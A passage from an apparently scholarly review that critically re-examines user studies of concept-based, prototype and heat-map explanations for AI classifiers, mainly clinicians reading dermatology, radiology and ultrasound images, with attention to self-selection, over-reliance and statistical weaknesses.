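### Who made corrections, and whether they helped

People changed concept values more often when the values disagreed with the reference labels. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the values that disagreed and 5% of those that agreed. In the email study, they changed 22% and 9%, respectively. On sparrows, people were right 88% of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79% of the time when they had changed none. There was no such benefit on emails (82% against 83%).

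Bogani and colleagues say the difference comes from the kind of concept, as it is easier to see whether a bird has a striped chest than to decide whether an email has an "operational tone". Two of the researchers independently labelled the study items, and they agreed on 90% of the sparrow concepts but only 74% of the email concepts.

Simple arithmetic supports this explanation. If a share a of the concept values is right, the sparrow participants' rates of change improve the list only when

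0.33 × (1 − a) > 0.05 × a,

which means when a is below about 87%. With the email participants' rates, the limit is about 71%. Above these limits, people spoil more correct values than they repair, even though they are much more likely to change a wrong value than a right one. Some of the changes were probably experiments rather than corrections, so the limits are approximate. Still, they suggest that the better a model's concepts are, the more careful its users have to be.

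The two studies differ in how much corrections could help, as well as in how easily people could judge the concepts. In tests without participants, the email model was 92.3% accurate with its own concepts and 93% accurate with the reference labels, so even a perfect expert could hardly have improved it. For the sparrows, the reference labels raised accuracy from 81.4% to 100%, although this was easy because the labels were assigned by species.

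About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study). When Bogani and colleagues left these people out of the sparrow analysis, the interactive group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the verdict-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). From this result, they conclude that people need to interact with the model to get its full benefit.

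Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but this comparison is open to self-selection because people chose whether to click. Those who did may be more careful, and would have done better in any group. The verdict-only group presumably contained just as many careless people, but nobody can identify and remove them because they had nothing to click on. Based on the published figures, the 30 people who never clicked were right about 77% of the time. If the verdict-only group had a similar split, its more careful members would have scored about 82%, and the interactive group's advantage would shrink from 7 points back to 4.

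Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that self-selection is unlikely to explain everything, because the same exclusion did not bring a comparable improvement in the email study. Their supplementary tables weaken this argument. The exclusion raised the interactive group's odds of a correct answer, relative to the unaided group, by 36% for sparrows and 24% for emails. The email result was not significant in the comparison with the verdict-only group, but it was in the same direction as the sparrow result. Changing a concept did not make people more accurate on a given email, so the rise in the email study probably reflects the kind of people who chose to click.

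Another weakness of the sparrow study is that the researchers excluded 38% of recruits, mostly for failing attention checks, and two thirds of those who failed were in the unaided group. To even out the groups, the researchers stopped assigning people entirely at random after the first 400, though the results were the same when they analysed only those 400. If the checks removed the least attentive people, the exclusions may have made the unaided group look better than it should, and so understated the benefit of support.

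### Blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller studies. In the larger one, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of Blackjack, a card game in which players try to get close to 21 without going over. A model suggested a move based on the cards, using concepts such as the total value of the player's hand. A move counted as correct if it matched a published strategy guide, whether or not the player won.

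The experiment had eight groups of 13 players. Four groups worked with a model that was 99% accurate in testing, and four with one that was 81% accurate. For each model, one group saw only the suggested move, another also saw the concepts, a third could also change the concepts with sliders, and the fourth had heat maps as well. The table shows how often players chose the correct move, leaving out the heat-map groups.

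| What players saw and did | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Could change concepts but did not | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Changed concepts | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Seeing the concepts improved accuracy (p = 0.042), but this result came from a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08. Of the 52 players who could change concepts, 23 did so. They seemed to benefit when the model was inaccurate, but the overall difference was not significant. The self-selection problem applies here too.

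Players who changed concepts also agreed with the model more often (87% of the time, against 77%). This did not make them more accurate with the accurate model. Furby and colleagues warn that changing concepts can lead to over-trust.

Bogani and colleagues criticise the small groups, the unusual task and the sliders, which let players give in-between values to concepts that are either true or false. They also criticise the lack of a group that played without support. Every player's first game was unaided, and accuracy in those games averaged 74.4%, but this is a weak baseline because players may have improved with practice in later games.

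### Twelve dermatology experts

Of these experiments, only the second study by Furby and colleagues involved clinicians. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each looked at ten photographs and decided whether they showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model displayed 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", which all participants could change. Half also saw heat maps. The model was 88% accurate in testing but 70% accurate on these ten images.

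The experts were right 78.3% of the time. The seven who changed concepts scored 78.6%, and the five who did not scored 78.0%. With so few people, the true difference could easily be ten points in either direction. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 81.7% with heat maps, but this difference was not significant either.

Their changes made the list of concepts more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis. In the knee simulation, by contrast, correcting two concepts greatly reduced the error. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model gives weight to different concepts than the experts do. Another reason may be that many of the changes were not meant as corrections. Furby and colleagues classed nearly half of them as adjustments, made to explore the model or by someone unsure of the right value.

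The experts agreed with the model's first diagnosis in 82% of cases when they left the concepts alone, and in 66% when they changed something. The model was right only 70% of the time, so Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that changing concepts protects against trusting it too much. But an expert who already disagrees with a diagnosis has more reason to change the concepts behind it, which would produce the same pattern even if the changes had no effect on trust.

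Bogani and colleagues point out that this study had no unaided group, no group that saw only the verdict, and no group that saw concepts without being able to change them. The score of 78.3% therefore can't show whether the model helped the experts, made no difference, or made them do worse.

The larger studies can't fill this gap, because clinicians differ from lay people in ways that could change the result in either direction. Clinicians know what the concepts mean, so they should be better at spotting wrong ones. But they also have less need to correct them, because a dermatologist who recognises a melanoma can overrule the model. Bogani and colleagues found the clearest benefit when people were unsure of the answer, which suggests that trainees or general practitioners might gain more than specialists.

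A real diagnosis also involves more choices. The email and sparrow studies had two possible answers, and the researchers limited the concepts to six to avoid overloading people. Telling many skin diseases apart would take a longer list, which a doctor would have to check during an appointment. Most patients do not have melanoma, but half the images in the dermatology study showed it, and the experts in that study had no patient history.

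## Clinicians' ratings of concept explanations

Asking doctors what they think of an explanation is much easier than measuring how it affects their diagnoses. Researchers usually ask whether the explanation is clear, whether it makes the doctor trust the model, whether it would be useful at work, and which of several explanations the doctor prefers. Most questionnaires use a scale from 1 to 5. In *Why Are Explainable AI Methods for Prostate Lesion Detection Rated Poorly by Radiologists?*, for example, Gulum, Trombley and colleagues (2024) asked ten radiologists how much they agreed that "This visualization makes me feel confident in the model's classification".

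Answers like these measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a radiologist can compare an explanation with the image but can't see how the network arrived at it. Ratings of usefulness record only whether a doctor expects an explanation to help, and that expectation may be wrong.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often overestimated how well they understood AI outputs. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 46 radiologists and trainees, 42 of whom called explainability a precondition for trust. Yet most also said that a model as good as a radiologist could have a place in their work even if it weren't explainable.

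### What 51 studies add up to

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 for studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. They found 51, with 861 participants in total and a median of 10 per study. Thirty-seven studies used heat maps or similar methods, and six used concept-based explanations. The review lists two studies as using a concept bottleneck.

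The table shows the direction of the results, counting only studies that measured the outcome explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions and accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Actionability | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

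Actionability, which had the best results, means whether an explanation is useful enough to act on. Researchers mostly measured it by asking clinicians, and 20 of 22 results were favourable. Safety, which had the worst results, means whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Researchers measured it by observing what clinicians did. In one of the two studies with negative safety results, clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, even on cases that the researchers had included because the AI misclassified them. In the other, more detailed explanations made diagnoses less accurate. Both positive safety results came from designs that made clinicians weigh alternatives, by showing them similar past cases or arguments for and against a diagnosis. Six safety studies are too few to say how often explanations do harm, but they show that favourable actionability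 results don't establish that explanations are safe.

Some other rows also look better than they are. Under preference, "positive" mostly means that clinicians had a clear favourite, whatever it was. Manz, Baecker and colleagues (2025), in *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI in clinical practice?*, found that pathologists grading prostate tissue preferred Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, but the review lists only heat-map methods for that study. Under decisions, Ud Din and colleagues count a study of 35 neurosurgeons as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% unaided to 88.5% with AI and heat maps. Accuracy was already 87.7% with the AI's prediction alone, and the difference between the two kinds of support was not significant.

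Ud Din and colleagues rate 31 studies, or about 60%, as having a high risk of bias, 13 as moderate and 8 as low, which adds up to 52 rather than 51. Any study with fewer than 10 clinicians counts as high risk, however good its design, and one with 10 to 19 counts as moderate at best. They admit these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. Since the median study had 10 participants, the rule alone could account for up to 25 of the 31 high-risk ratings. It also treats imprecision as bias, although a small sample makes a result less precise without skewing it in a particular direction.

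The total of 861 "clinicians" includes 118 people who were not medical experts. They took part in a study of counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change to alter the model's prediction. Ud Din and colleagues treat this study as their strongest evidence for explaining by example. Radiologists may feel differently, since Ketabi and colleagues' respondents chose counterfactuals least often, at 33%.

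The selection of studies has weaknesses too. Two reviewers screened a trial batch of 86 abstracts and agreed on 78% of them, but only one person screened each of the rest. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then helped with screening and data extraction. People checked every study that went into the review, but Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's output may have influenced those checks. Their reference list also leaves out Chanda and colleagues' melanoma study, perhaps because the search required terms such as "survey" or "questionnaire".

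Ud Din and colleagues conclude from this evidence that explanations based on concepts or examples are more promising than heat maps. The original studies support the claim about concepts less strongly than their review suggests.

### Five gastroenterologists

*Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) reports no agreement among gastroenterologists that concept-based explanations were preferable to gradient-based ones. The review, however, says that they explicitly preferred the concept-based ones. The researchers trained a network to tell normal from abnormal endoscopy images and sent five experienced specialists a questionnaire with several post-hoc explanations of it. These included Grad-CAM heat maps, TCAV plots of how much the concepts "polyp" and "instrument" mattered to the network, and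 separate heat maps for each concept, made with concept relevance propagation (CRP).

Three of the five doctors liked Grad-CAM, three liked the TCAV plots, and two liked the CRP maps, which the other three disliked. Several found that the CRP maps contained too much information for clinical use. When asked to choose, one doctor picked Grad-CAM and another picked a table relating concepts to typical cases. A third would use Grad-CAM to find abnormalities and CRP to characterise them, a fourth wanted a combination, and the last wanted no explanations during procedures. Storås and colleagues conclude that the methods don't meet the requirements for clinical use, though they can help developers.

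The study also shows that doctors' ratings can be a poor guide to faithfulness. Most of the doctors liked the TCAV plots, and one thought they were useful for checking whether the model relied on the right patterns. In these plots, instruments had no significant effect on the network's decisions, which seemed sensible because instruments appear in both normal and abnormal images. But the CRP maps, which most of the doctors disliked, suggested that the network treated an instrument as evidence that the image was normal. To test this, Storås and colleagues pasted instruments into images that had none. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3% to 78.3%, while accuracy on normal images rose from 94.9% to 96.7%. The network was using instruments as a shortcut, which could make it miss disease.

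### Two kinds of explanation for prostate scans

Ud Din and colleagues also compare studies of prostate MRI and take them as evidence that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. Ten radiologists rated heat maps poorly, while seven others responded well to interactive explanations based on concepts.

The ratings of the heat maps were less negative than this summary implies. Gulum and colleagues tested nine methods, and average usefulness scores ranged from 2.0 to 3.8 out of 5. Seven of the nine scored above the midpoint. The radiologists disliked noisy maps and maps that marked inflammation instead of the lesion, but some methods helped them find lesions, raising their F1 score by up to 20%.

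The ratings were also not a reliable guide to which methods helped. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity with a reference image, had the best rating of the five standard methods and also increased accuracy the most. But SHAP had the worst rating of all and seemed to improve detection, while SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, had a better rating and seemed to make detection worse. With only about 40 readings per method, some of these differences may be chance. Gulum and colleagues also hid the network's prediction from the radiologists to avoid biasing them, so the radiologists apparently had to rate how well a map explained a decision they hadn't seen.

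*Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI* (Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that explains its classifications using features from PI-RADS, the standard scoring system for prostate MRI. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reported that the study covered 3,260 lesions in 1,224 men and that the model detected 93% of clinically significant cancers. According to Ud Din and colleagues, results from seven radiologists were positive for understanding, trust and the accuracy of their PI-RADS scores.

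The contrast between the two studies doesn't show that radiologists prefer concepts, because too much else differed. The studies used different networks, patients and tasks, the heat-map network worked from only one type of MRI image, and the concept explanations were interactive. The seven radiologists may have liked the familiar vocabulary, the chance to interact with the model, or a better detector. Under the review's rule, a study with seven participants has a high risk of bias. A fairer test would use one network and one group of radiologists, and show each radiologist heat maps for some patients and PI-RADS features for others.

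### How doctors explain a diagnosis themselves

Doctors may like concept explanations partly because they already use concepts with one another. In Ketabi and colleagues' survey, 44 of the 46 respondents said they explain a diagnosis to colleagues by pointing to important imaging features. When asked what would make a model explainable, 86% of the radiologists with more than ten years' experience chose standard terms and scores, such as BI-RADS, but none of the residents did. Experience alone can't easily explain such a complete split, and the wording of the question may have contributed. Heat maps were popular with both groups, at 79% and 65%, so an interest in concepts doesn't imply a dislike of heat maps.

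*Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* (Allen, Yawson and colleagues, 2024) reports that during the design of CheXplain, a tool for chest X-rays, doctors wanted explanations to include probabilities and professional knowledge. The doctors tried to understand a result only when it bore on a diagnosis they were already considering. A list of concepts that is the same for every patient doesn't adapt to the diagnosis a doctor is considering.

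Surveys usually offer a list of answers to tick. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, had eight physicians write explanations in their own words before they saw any from the AI. The physicians read ten reports of real patients who had briefly lost consciousness, and decided whether each had had an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles epilepsy but has psychological causes. Most often, they justified a diagnosis by saying that the case was typical of it. Ruling out the other diagnoses came second and listing symptoms third, and many explanations combined these patterns. One read: "Typical anamnesis and description of the seizure, no indications for differential diagnoses." (Anamnesis is the patient's history.)

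The physicians then rated three kinds of explanation that software had written from templates. One named two findings that supported the diagnosis, another described what would have changed it, and the third gave reasons for ruling out the alternatives. The supporting findings were rated the clearest and most plausible. Explanations that ruled out alternatives scored low, even though the physicians had often argued that way themselves. Most would not use explanations like the AI's with a colleague. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the predictions and explanations were, and they disliked getting the same kinds of argument for easy and difficult cases.

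The display of a concept bottleneck model most resembles the list of symptoms. It doesn't show whether the case is typical, and it is poorly suited to ruling out diagnoses, which doctors often do by noting that a finding is absent. In a linear model, an absent finding has a value near zero, so it adds almost nothing to the sum. The invented mammogram model from earlier gave one patient 0.1 for benign calcification, with a weight of −2.0. The resulting contribution of −0.2 looks like slight evidence against cancer, but a radiologist would more likely say that the lack of benign calcification makes cancer more probable.

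The software could count a low value for benign calcification towards cancer by comparing each value with the average patient's. If the average were 0.6, the contribution would be −2.0 × (0.1 − 0.6) = +1.0. The model and its prediction would stay the same.

### Proto-Caps: helpful ratings and wrong diagnoses

*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024), a small study from Ulm, Germany, best tests whether explanations help the doctors who like them. It recorded both the opinions and the diagnoses of radiologists using Proto-Caps, a network that estimates how likely a lung nodule on a CT scan is to be malignant. The network scores attributes that radiologists use, such as spiculation and the sharpness of the margin, from 1 to 5, and finds the most similar stored example for each attribute. It computes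 malignancy from its internal descriptions of these examples, not from the scores shown on the screen.

In earlier tests, Proto-Caps was 93% accurate for malignancy and 92% accurate on average for the attributes. *FunnyNodules* (2025) tests it on a dataset in which the true attributes are known, a check that questionnaires cannot provide. Proto-Caps scored between 0.86 and 0.995 out of 1 for choosing examples with the right attributes and for predicting the diagnosis from them.

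Gallée and colleagues asked six radiologists from their own hospital to judge 36 nodules, selected so that the model was wrong on half of them. The radiologists saw only the predicted malignancy for 12 nodules, also saw the attribute scores for another 12, and saw both the scores and the example images for the rest.

Five of the six radiologists said that the attribute scores helped them judge malignancy, and three said that the examples did. They described the explanations as a second opinion and a reminder of criteria to check. When the model was right, their diagnoses were most accurate with both scores and examples. When it was wrong, adding only the scores to the prediction made little difference, but adding both made the radiologists less accurate than they were with the prediction alone. The explanations had no clear effect on their confidence in correct predictions, but their confidence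 in wrong predictions tended to rise with the amount of explanation.

These are tendencies among six radiologists working in unusual conditions. They saw a single flat slice of each nodule and had no patient history, which may have made them more willing to follow the model. The high share of wrong predictions also exaggerates the harm. If the model were right 93% of the time, as in the earlier tests, the full explanation would lower overall accuracy only if it reduced accuracy on wrong cases by more than 13 times as much as it raised accuracy on right ones (0.93/0.07 ≈ 13.3). But the full explanation weakened the radiologists' independent judgement in the cases the model got wrong, where that judgement matters most.

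Ud Din and colleagues discuss the Proto-Caps result in their section on heat maps, although it concerns attribute scores and prototypes. They write elsewhere that concept-based and example-based methods support good judgement without making clinicians complacent, but the Proto-Caps study is evidence against that claim.

In an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues (2024), physicians paid no more attention to the AI's explanations when its recommendations were unsafe than when they were safe. This may help explain how a doctor can value an explanation and still accept bad advice.

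## Reader studies: what changes when clinicians see the concepts

To test whether concepts help clinicians, a study has to show them the same predictions with and without the concepts, as Stan and colleagues recommend. Comparing a concept model with no AI measures the benefit of the model as a whole. Suppose dermatologists classify 66% of moles correctly on their own, 72% when they see only the model's prediction, and 73% when they also see its concepts. Six of the seven points gained come from having a good classifier, and an equally accurate black box would have supplied them without anyone labelling concepts.

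These are the rounded results of the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues.

### Three rounds with the same moles

Their model looks for ten characteristics of melanoma and eight of harmless moles (nevi). The researchers had it predict melanoma when it found at least two melanoma characteristics, because this threshold best balanced missed melanomas against false alarms. On test images, the model's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and nevi it classified correctly, was 81%. An ordinary network of the same type, trained without the characteristics, scored 80%. Each figure is uncertain by about five points in either direction, so Chanda and colleagues go too far when they say that this result refutes the trade-off between performance and interpretability.

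They also report that the concept model's heat-map values were 35.9 times as high inside the mole as outside, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary network. But training had penalised the concept model whenever its heat maps differed from regions that dermatologists had outlined, so this mainly shows that the penalty worked. The dermatologists who labelled the training images also knew each diagnosis in advance and may have picked characteristics to fit it.

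The reader study had 116 participants: 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and a nurse consultant. Each judged 15 images, about half of them melanomas. In the first round they worked alone, choosing characteristics from the model's list and marking them on the image. In the second round they saw the model's diagnosis. In the third they also saw the characteristics it had detected, described in words and outlined on the image.

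| | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Seeing the model's verdict clearly improved clinicians' accuracy, but adding the characteristics did not significantly improve it further (P = 0.34). With the characteristics, 52 clinicians did better, 34 did worse and 30 stayed the same. Even with the explanations, clinicians were less accurate than if they had copied every verdict from the model, which was about 81% accurate.

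The figures on agreement suggest why the explanations made so little difference. If the model was right on 81% of the images, clinicians must have followed its correct verdicts about 80% of the time without explanations and 82% with them. They also followed its wrong verdicts more often. The expected change in accuracy, in percentage points, is therefore roughly

0.81 × 1.8 − 0.19 × 4.9 ≈ 0.5.

Explanations helped clinicians when the model's verdict was correct, but about two thirds of that gain was lost because clinicians also followed wrong verdicts more often. That increase was not statistically significant (P = 0.126), so the true loss could be larger, or there may be none.

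Confidence and trust rose more clearly. Chanda and colleagues report that clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses increased by 12% and their trust in the model's by 18%. These percentages exaggerate the change. On the ten-point scales, average confidence rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 and average trust from about 6.7 to 7.0, an increase of 3% to 4% in each case. The researchers seem to have calculated the percentage change for each image and then averaged those changes. With that method, a rise from 4 to 8 counts as +100% but a fall from 8 to 4 as only −50%, so the average can be positive even if scores haven't risen overall.

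The third screen also showed clinicians whether the model had "strong" or "some" evidence for a characteristic. Their trust was almost the same in both cases (6.95 and 6.96), although a main purpose of explanations is to warn clinicians about doubtful predictions.

### Dermatologists who disagree about the reasons

Clinicians had chosen characteristics themselves in the first round, so Chanda and colleagues could compare the clinicians' reasons with the model's. They used the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared items divided by the combined length of the two lists. If a clinician and the model each name three characteristics and share one, the coefficient is 2/6, or 0.33. The average was 0.27 between the model and a clinician, and 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same mole.

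The model therefore agreed with dermatologists about as well as they agreed with one another. Chanda and colleagues call this strong alignment, but it also means that dermatologists mostly gave different reasons from one another. A concept model is meant to let a doctor check each finding, which is harder if a colleague would have listed other findings. Overlap was higher when the model and clinician both diagnosed melanoma (0.46) than when both diagnosed a nevus (0.23). For nevi, the model's most common explanation was "melanoma simulator", a label that one annotator had used for most of the nevi and that many participants rejected.

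Trust was modestly related to how much the clinician's reasons overlapped with the model's. When both diagnosed melanoma, the correlation between overlap and trust was 0.23. For nevi it was slightly negative.

### A significant gain in the eye-tracking study

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a significant improvement. Seventy-six dermatologists each judged 16 images, half of them melanomas, first with only the model's diagnosis and then with its explanation as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Each image is worth 6.25 points in this test, so the average gain was a little under half an image per dermatologist.

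Most participants did the study online while a webcam tracked their eyes, and their accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0%. Another 25 wore a dedicated eye-tracking device, and their accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%. The second increase was not statistically significant, but a sample of 25 is usually too small to detect an effect of this size.

The two melanoma studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The P values imply that the 2024 result is compatible with a range from a loss of one point to a gain of almost three, and the 2025 result with a gain of between about half a point and five points. A true gain of two points would fit both. The researchers suggest that the later study might have found a larger gain because its model was more accurate, participants did not have to rate confidence and trust for every image, and the screen left out explanations in which the model had little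 confidence.

Eye tracking showed that dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the model than when they agreed (19.6 versus 14.2 with only the verdict, and 22.7 versus 16.7 with explanations). They evidently looked harder when they disagreed, but the counts don't show whether they were checking the characteristics the model listed or just looking at the mole again.

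### Why the gain may not come from the concepts

Everyone in the eye-tracking study saw the explanations in the second round, which used the same images in the same order, about three weeks later on average. Participants were not told that the images were the same. Chanda and colleagues argue that memory is unlikely to have affected the results, citing studies in which radiologists were poor at recognising images they had seen before. However, people can improve without remembering a particular mole, because they have practised the task and know roughly how far to trust the model. They may also have been more attentive in one round than the other, as the researchers acknowledge. No group saw the model's verdicts without explanations twice, so nobody knows how much accuracy would have risen through repetition alone. Showing the explanations first to a randomly chosen half of the participants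 would have largely solved this problem.

The 2024 study has the same weakness, which there also affects the benefit of AI. Most of the clinicians had already spent a round examining each mole and marking its characteristics before they saw any verdict.

The other problem is that the newer model's diagnosis doesn't have to be based on the characteristics it predicts. The 2024 version, which used a fixed rule, could learn only from annotated images, and this limited its accuracy. The researchers therefore gave its successor two output layers, one that predicts the characteristics and one that predicts the diagnosis. Images without annotations train only the diagnosis layer. As in MedCBR, the newer model could detect no melanoma characteristics and still report melanoma.

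The result is still a finding about what dermatologists do when a screen lists characteristics, but it can't count as evidence for concept bottlenecks, since the diagnosis and the listed reasons came from separate layers. The design improved accuracy over an ordinary network on images from the same sources as the training data (86.5% versus 83.6%). On images from a clinic the model had not seen, the two performed about the same (76.9% versus 77.1%).

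The study also needed to show clinicians the same AI verdicts in both rounds. The methods imply that it did, but the abstract says the comparison was with "a standard AI system lacking explanatory features". If the first round used the ordinary network, the difference in accuracy between the two models could account for most of the gain. Both melanoma studies also combined words with outlined regions in their explanations, so neither can separate the effect of naming a characteristic from the effect of showing where it is.

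### Guessing a fetus's age with prototypes

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested image-based explanations. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images of the head. Judging age by eye was unfamiliar to them, since sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart. The model, a modified ProtoPNet, gives the age as a range of about two weeks and shows prototypes, which are parts of training images that resemble the new image. It displayed four prototypes at a time, which accounted for 80% of its reasoning on average, so the explanation was incomplete.

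Working alone, the clinicians were wrong by an average of 23.5 days. Seeing the model's estimate reduced the error to 15.7 days, and adding the prototypes reduced it to 14.3. The model's average error was 9.4 days. The improvement from adding the prototypes was not significant (P = 0.6), but Nicolson and colleagues used a test meant for separate groups, although the same ten people took part in each stage. A paired test on the changes they publish for each person gives a P value of about 0.35. With only ten people, the true effect could be anything from an improvement of four and a half days to a worsening of nearly two.

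Six participants improved with the prototypes and four got worse, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. One participant's estimates fell within the model's range 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them, and their error shrank by 7.1 days. Another participant's estimates fell within the range less often with explanations, dropping from 97% to 69%, and became 4.4 days less accurate. This participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at the predictions. A different participant took the validation-first position and saw no need for explanations if the algorithm had been proven accurate.

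Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to have improved (r = −0.74 between perceived helpfulness and change in error). Doctors' opinions match their performance less closely in most such comparisons. But nothing known beforehand, including experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not use the finding to decide who should see explanations. Trust in the model did not rise, and participants were less comfortable with using machine learning for this task at the end of the study than at the start.

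### Measuring appropriate reliance

Nicolson and colleagues also measured whether people followed the model at the right times. For each image, let p₁ be the clinician's unaided estimate, p₂ the estimate after seeing the model's output, m the model's estimate and y the true age. The clinician relied on the model if the estimate moved towards it,

|p₂ − m| < |p₁ − m|,

and the model deserved to be relied on if it was closer to the truth than the clinician had been,

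|m − y| < |p₁ − y|.

Reliance is appropriate when clinicians move towards a better model or do not move towards a worse one. Moving towards a worse model is over-reliance, and failing to move towards a better one is under-reliance.

Suppose a sonographer estimates a gestational age of 180 days, the model predicts 195, and she changes her estimate to 190. If the true age is 200 days, her reliance was appropriate. If it is 182, she over-relied, because her first estimate was better than the model's.

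This definition avoids having to decide how close an estimate must be to count as correct, but it can count a change as appropriate even when it makes the estimate worse. If the true age is 200 days and the model predicts 205, a sonographer who changes her estimate from 180 to 225 has moved closer to a more accurate prediction, so her reliance counts as appropriate even though her error has grown from 20 days to 25. More importantly, someone who always copies the model gets full credit whenever the model is better. When the model is much more accurate than the clinicians, a high score may reflect copying rather than judgement.

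Clinicians relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of images when they saw only its estimate and 69.2% when they also saw the prototypes, but the difference was not significant. Even with the prototypes, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance, and these clinicians lost more accuracy by ignoring a good model than by trusting it too much.

### Breast and prostate readers

*A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system for improving clinical breast ultrasound* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports larger improvements, but mostly from the less informative comparison. Its prototype network, MUP-Net, combines ordinary greyscale ultrasound images with ultrasound maps of blood flow and tissue stiffness. The network learns its prototypes only from clear-cut cases, so that radiologists see typical benign and malignant examples. Nine radiologists first judged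 120 breast lesions, half of them malignant, without help. They then saw the probability of cancer, six prototypes and each prototype's contribution, and could revise their answers.

With the system's help, the radiologists' average accuracy in telling benign from malignant lesions rose from 73.7% to 78.7%. The three least experienced radiologists gained 7.5 points and the three most experienced gained 2.5. One radiologist with a year of experience went from 63.3% to 75.8%, while two of the senior radiologists did not improve. Another junior radiologist recommended biopsies for 42 of the 60 benign lesions without the system and 32 with it.

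These results compare reading with the AI's prediction and prototypes to reading without AI. The probability alone could plausibly have helped the juniors just as much, because the network was more accurate than they were. Yan and colleagues also tested radiologists with only the probability, and report that they made better assessments with the prototypes. The main article doesn't give the size of the difference, so it doesn't show how much the prototypes helped.

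One of their examples shows what an explanation might add. The network gave a malignant lesion a probability of 55%, which is of little use on its own. The largest single contribution, 33%, came from a malignant prototype in the greyscale image, and three of the nine radiologists raised their level of suspicion. We can't tell from this example whether they were responding to the prototype or to the 55%.

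*Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI* is the closest counterpart for prostate MRI, since its model explains its classifications with features radiologists already use. According to Diagnostic Imaging, co-author Tobias Penzkofer and colleagues wrote that this feedback may help with ambiguous cases and help readers spot the model's obvious mistakes. Both are reasonable hopes, and testing them would mean comparing readers who see the features with readers who see only the classification, and looking separately at the cases the model gets wrong.

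### Words, heat maps and similar images

Studies of other explanation formats have used stronger designs. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students judged 80 chest X-rays each. For every image, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia. Participants saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a short written explanation, and 20 with both. The researchers randomised the order of the four conditions, registered their plan in advance and arranged for 30% of the suggestions to be wrong.

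Across all images, the explanation format made no significant difference to accuracy. When the suggestion was wrong, however, participants who saw only the written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Participants still liked the written explanations best and heat maps least.

Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. Accurate explanations helped when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, people who saw them were 10.1 points more likely to accept it than people who saw no explanation. A sentence can describe real features of an X-ray and still support a false conclusion. The same problem can arise with concept models, because a model can correctly detect a feature such as "grey patterns" and still give a wrong diagnosis.

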